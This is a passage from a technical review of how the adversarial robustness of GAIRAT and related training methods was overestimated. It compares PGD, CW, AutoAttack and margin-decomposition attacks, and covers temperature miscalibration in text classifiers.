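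Both groups' black-box attacks repeatedly query the network under attack. A transfer attack would be a useful independent check, because it creates adversarial examples on a different network and then tries them on the GAIRAT network, so it needs neither the GAIRAT network's gradients nor its output scores.

### What larger budgets show

Kanai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with larger budgets on networks trained at 8/255. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

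| Method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 48.0 | 28.6 | 13.6 |
| GAIRAT | 37.7 | 19 | 7.8 |
| MAIL | 39.6 | 20.2 | 7.9 |

Accuracy falls steadily for all three methods, with no sign that AutoAttack gets stuck. This is weak evidence about masking, however, because AutoAttack includes attacks that already overcome whatever makes PGD fail. The more informative test would be to run ordinary PGD with increasingly large budgets and check whether GAIRAT's accuracy reaches zero.

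The results are better evidence of GAIRAT's real weakness. If AT's accuracy falls evenly between 8/255 and 12/255, it reaches GAIRAT's 8/255 accuracy of 37.7% at about 10/255. Fooling the same share of images therefore takes a budget about a quarter larger against AT than against GAIRAT. AT matches GAIRAT's 12/255 accuracy at a budget between 14/255 and 15/255, so the difference is not limited to the usual budget.

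### Three explanations, two of them compatible

People who say that GAIRAT masks its gradients may mean that the gradients vanish, or that they exist but the cross-entropy combines them badly. A different explanation for the drop is that the network is weaker in directions that PGD does not search. This weakness can coexist with badly combined gradients, which affect the measurement of robustness rather than the network itself.

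Gradients can vanish inside the network or in the softmax. If they vanished inside the network, the CW attack would be weakened too, and exact gradients would not be as useful against GAIRAT as against AT. If they vanished in the softmax, the logit scaling attack would be weaker than plain PGD on GAIRAT, but it is stronger.

A poor gradient direction explains the results better. Changing only the attack's loss from cross-entropy to CW removes GAIRAT's lead, as we would expect from the worked example of logit scaling.

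Results from the individual components of AutoAttack also suggest that PGD failed because of its loss. When Kanai and colleagues ran the components separately on CIFAR-10, nearly all the methods that favour hard images were still more accurate than AT under APGD with cross-entropy. APGD adapts its step size, so a badly chosen step was not the main reason that PGD failed. The methods lost their advantage only against the other components, which target specific classes or search without gradients.

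CW is also limited because it follows only the highest-scoring wrong class, the runner-up, at each step. Kanai and colleagues measured the cross-entropy gradient with different classes as the label and found it smaller for the runner-up than for a class picked at random. They infer that the runner-up is often not the class whose logit an attacker can change fastest. Part of the difference may come from the runner-up's higher probability, which shrinks its cross-entropy gradient. The finding is still a reason to attack every wrong class in turn, as AutoAttack does.

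In tests by Fakorede and colleagues, moving from CW to AutoAttack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by 8.1 points on ResNet-18, compared with 3.8 for AT. On the wide network, the drop was 2.7 points for GAIRAT and 3.3 for AT. CW detects the problem on both networks but can greatly understate its size.

The evidence therefore suggests that the drop comes from both poor gradient directions in the standard attack and real weakness in the model. Whether the first counts as gradient masking depends mostly on the definition. Athalye and colleagues apply the term to defences that lack useful gradients, but GAIRAT has useful gradients when the attacker chooses a suitable loss. GAIRAT does qualify under a broader definition that covers any property that makes a standard gradient attack fail.

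### The missing experiment

These results don't show whether PGD fails to find high cross-entropy values or finds them at points where the prediction is still correct.

One experiment could show whether PGD misses these adversarial examples because its search fails or because maximizing the cross-entropy is the wrong goal. It would take the test images that survive PGD but fail under AutoAttack, run PGD again from AutoAttack's adversarial examples, and compare the final cross-entropy with that of the original PGD run. The second run is needed because AutoAttack only has to cause a misclassification, not find the highest loss. If the second run reaches a higher loss, the original search failed. If the loss stays lower, or PGD moves the image back to the correct class, maximizing the cross-entropy was the wrong goal for that image.

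Researchers could also test for vanishing gradients on the same networks, without any new training. They could count the pixels whose gradient is exactly zero and repeat the attack in 64-bit arithmetic. If accuracy hardly changed, rounding could not be the cause.

### More steps and more restarts

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* tested convergence by running PGD at six lengths from 10 to 100 steps, but this test was less strict than it appears. All six attacks used the same step size, one fortieth of the budget, so 10 steps can change a pixel by at most a quarter of the budget and 20 steps by half. Crossing the permitted region from one side to the other takes 80 steps. The results of the shorter runs therefore partly reflect how far the attack can move a pixel, and only the longest runs test convergence fairly.

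Even a perfect convergence test would not have exposed the problem, because a truly robust network would produce the same flat curve. Hitaj and colleagues mention a 200-step run from the public review discussion of the GAIRAT paper, which has the same limitation.

PGD+, which uses restarts, lowered the accuracy of GAIRAT and GAIR-TRADES by more than that of their baselines. This was a partial warning, but it was easy to overlook because both weighted methods were still ahead afterwards. Large drops also occur in methods that don't reweight images. FAT's best checkpoint lost 5.10 points between PGD-20 and PGD+, more than twice as much as GAIRAT's. Restarts help when a search gets stuck in different places from different starting points, but they help less when the loss leads the search in the same bad directions each time.

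### Choosing the checkpoint with the attack that reports the result

The GAIRAT paper used PGD-20 to report each method's robust accuracy and also to select its best checkpoint, because PGD+ took too much compute to use for selection. This is a problem for a method whose robustness PGD overestimates, even if the researchers select checkpoints on a separate validation set.

Accuracy under PGD equals true robust accuracy plus the amount by which PGD overestimates it. Suppose one checkpoint has a true robust accuracy of 46% and scores 54% under PGD, while another has 41% and scores 57%. Selecting by PGD accuracy would pick the second checkpoint, which is five points less robust, and a larger validation set would only make this choice more consistent.

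The timing in the GAIRAT paper makes such an effect plausible. GAIRAT's checkpoints with the highest PGD-20 accuracy came after about 30 epochs of unequal weights. For GAIR-TRADES, the checkpoints selected by PGD-20 accuracy came between epochs 90 and 98, compared with 76 to 79 for TRADES. Plotting AutoAttack accuracy by epoch would show whether earlier checkpoints were more robust.

The same bias could affect the design of the method. The GAIRAT paper compared weight functions, values of λ and burn-in periods under PGD-20, and steeper weights looked better. In each comparison, a setting that increased the overestimate of robustness would have looked as good as one that improved robustness.

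Using a short margin attack on separate validation images would remove most of the bias at about the same cost.

### Related failures that a CW attack misses

Three checks exposed GAIRAT's weakness: a CW attack, a sweep over logit scales and AutoAttack. The CW attack takes the least compute, since it needs no more steps than PGD, but it would have missed some closely related failures.

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) examined 17 defences, but not GAIRAT or MAIL. They noticed that the margin loss has two parts, the logit of the strongest wrong class and the negative of the true class's logit, and an attack tries to raise both. If the gradients of the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, even when the smaller one leads to an adversarial example.

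In their illustration, an attack can move a single input from 0 to anywhere between −2 and +2. The true class's logit has a larger gradient than the wrong class's, and it leads the attack to +2, where the prediction is still correct. The adversarial examples are near −2, and the attack would have found them by following only the wrong class's logit.

Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance at the pixels where the two gradients disagree. They add up the size of the combined gradient over the pixels where the first part is larger, do the same where the second is larger, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. A ratio near 1 means that neither part dominates. A high ratio is only a warning, because the ratio can change during the attack. MART had a higher ratio than a defence called Sense but was 11 points more robust.

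The margin decomposition attack spends its first 20 steps on one of the two parts of the loss, switching parts at each restart, and the next 80 on the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and gradually shrinks to zero. On six of the 17 defences, the attack brought accuracy more than two percentage points lower than the best of four other untargeted attacks did.

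The table compares such defences with the weighting methods. The figures for AT, GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA are from Kanai and colleagues and use ResNet-18. The others are from Ma and colleagues, who tested wide networks and ran PGD with five restarts of 100 steps.

| Method | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 52.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 55.0 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
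| MMA | 51.6 | 51.0 | 37.2 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 69.56 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral training | 61.20 | 61.50 | 36.61 |
| Sense | 60.61 | 60.68 | 34.19 |

Switching from PGD to CW lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by 22 points but barely changes the accuracy of the last five methods, which lose 14 to 37 points under AutoAttack. A researcher who added only a CW test after seeing GAIRAT's results would have accepted 73% for a network whose robust accuracy is at most 36%.

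Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training all use label smoothing, which trains a network to assign some probability to the wrong classes. When Ma and colleagues added strong smoothing to AT, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, a gain about as large as GAIRAT's, while accuracy under margin decomposition fell from 44.70% to 44.54%. Label smoothing evidently raised the PGD score without making the network more robust.

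GAIRAT may share part of this mechanism. When a network gives similar probabilities to many wrong classes, the cross-entropy averages their gradients, which may largely cancel and leave mainly the push to lower the true class's logit. Ma and colleagues found that on their imbalanced networks, attacking the cross-entropy was about as effective as attacking the true class's logit alone. CW restores a strong enough push towards the runner-up class on GAIRAT, but not on those networks.

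Fakorede and colleagues' second ensemble, which includes margin decomposition, lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 points more than AutoAttack did, and MAIL's by less than 0.1 points more. This does not rule out imbalanced gradients, because AutoAttack also overcomes most of the imbalance in networks known to have it. Comparing CW with margin decomposition run on its own would be a better test.

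### Overconfident text classifiers

Rescaling the logits exposed a similar illusion of robustness in language processing. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied networks that classify short texts. The attacks change words or characters and use the network's output probabilities to decide which changes help. If the network is almost equally confident about every input, these probabilities give the attacks very little guidance.

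Their simplest demonstration requires no further training. They divided the logits of a trained film-review classifier by a small temperature, which made it extremely confident but left every prediction unchanged. Its accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words, rose from 20.42% to 59.29%, even though the network was just as easy to fool as before.

Training can produce the same effect by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training, normalises its gradients. Raina and colleagues traced the extreme confidence of DDi-AT models to this step, and adding it to other training methods had a similar result.

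To fix this, they choose a new temperature before the attack so that the network's probabilities fit a set of labelled examples as well as possible. The attacker searches for adversarial texts on this calibrated copy of the network, then tries them on the original. The table gives accuracy without calibration before the slash and with calibration after it.

| Network | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
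| Same classifier, low temperature | 59.29 / 20.45 | 65.60 / 21.64 |
| DDi-AT | 61.07 / 23.08 | 66.73 / 22.89 |
| PGD training with normalised gradients | 64.45 / 25.20 | 67.02 / 25.74 |

The untouched classifier scored 20.42% and 20.11%, so calibration removed nearly all of the apparent gain. Masking by itself produces this pattern, in which accuracy returns to about the baseline. GAIRAT fell well below AT, which needs a further explanation.

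These classifiers were too confident, so the attacker had to shrink their logits. GAIRAT needs the opposite correction because its logits are too close together for PGD. A sweep over scales has to include values above and below 1 to catch both problems.

Calibration is not always enough to reveal gradient masking. Raina and colleagues also used a very high temperature to make the classifier's confidence extremely low, which raised its accuracy under DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, to 32.18%. Calibration lowered that accuracy only to 31.52%, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack was most successful lowered it to 21.98%. The direct search is closer to how Hitaj and colleagues found their scale of 10.

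The two cases still have different causes. Film reviews are classified as either positive or negative, so there is only one wrong class, and changing the temperature cannot change how the attack weights wrong classes against each other. The text attacks probably fail because they cannot distinguish nearly identical probabilities.

A transfer attack was less effective than rescaling. Texts that fooled the ordinary classifier also lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but it stayed above the ordinary classifier's. If the same is true of image networks, a transfer attack could confirm that PGD overestimates GAIRAT's robustness but might not show by how much.

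### How evaluation practice changed

AutoAttack, now the standard test, was already available when GAIRAT appeared, and the GAIRAT paper used it on GAIR-RST, so GAIRAT's failure did not lead to its creation. Hitaj et al. called their result an "alarm bell" about how fragile defences are and how hard they are to assess. Kanai et al. and Fakorede et al. cite the weakness of GAIRAT and MAIL as a reason for their own methods. Kanai et al. also suggest that earlier methods focused on PGD because AutoAttack was still fairly new.

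AutoAttack has since become the usual basis for comparison. RobustBench ranks networks by it, and nearly all later papers on instance weighting report it alongside PGD. RobustBench restricts its main rankings to networks that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop to make a prediction. AutoAttack's code warns users about violations of several of these conditions.

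These rules and warnings mainly address the kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. They would probably not have flagged GAIRAT, which trains an ordinary network with useful gradients and no random components. The attacks in AutoAttack that do not rely on cross-entropy expose GAIRAT's weakness.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The ensemble from Ma and colleagues, which replaces two of AutoAttack's four attacks with versions of margin decomposition, gave a lower accuracy on 13 of the 17 defences, the same on two and a slightly higher one on the other two. The largest reduction was only 0.40 points, so AutoAttack was close to the best known result even on imbalanced networks. The overestimate can be larger when a defence has unusual components, as the two-point correction to MeanSparse's record showed.

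Recent work has moved towards attacks that adapt to each network or image. The 2025 method of Yunrui Yu and colleagues uses a separate logit scale for every image, and Lee and colleagues used the adaptive auto attack in 2026. For text classifiers, Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation include temperature scaling, with simple calibration as the minimum.
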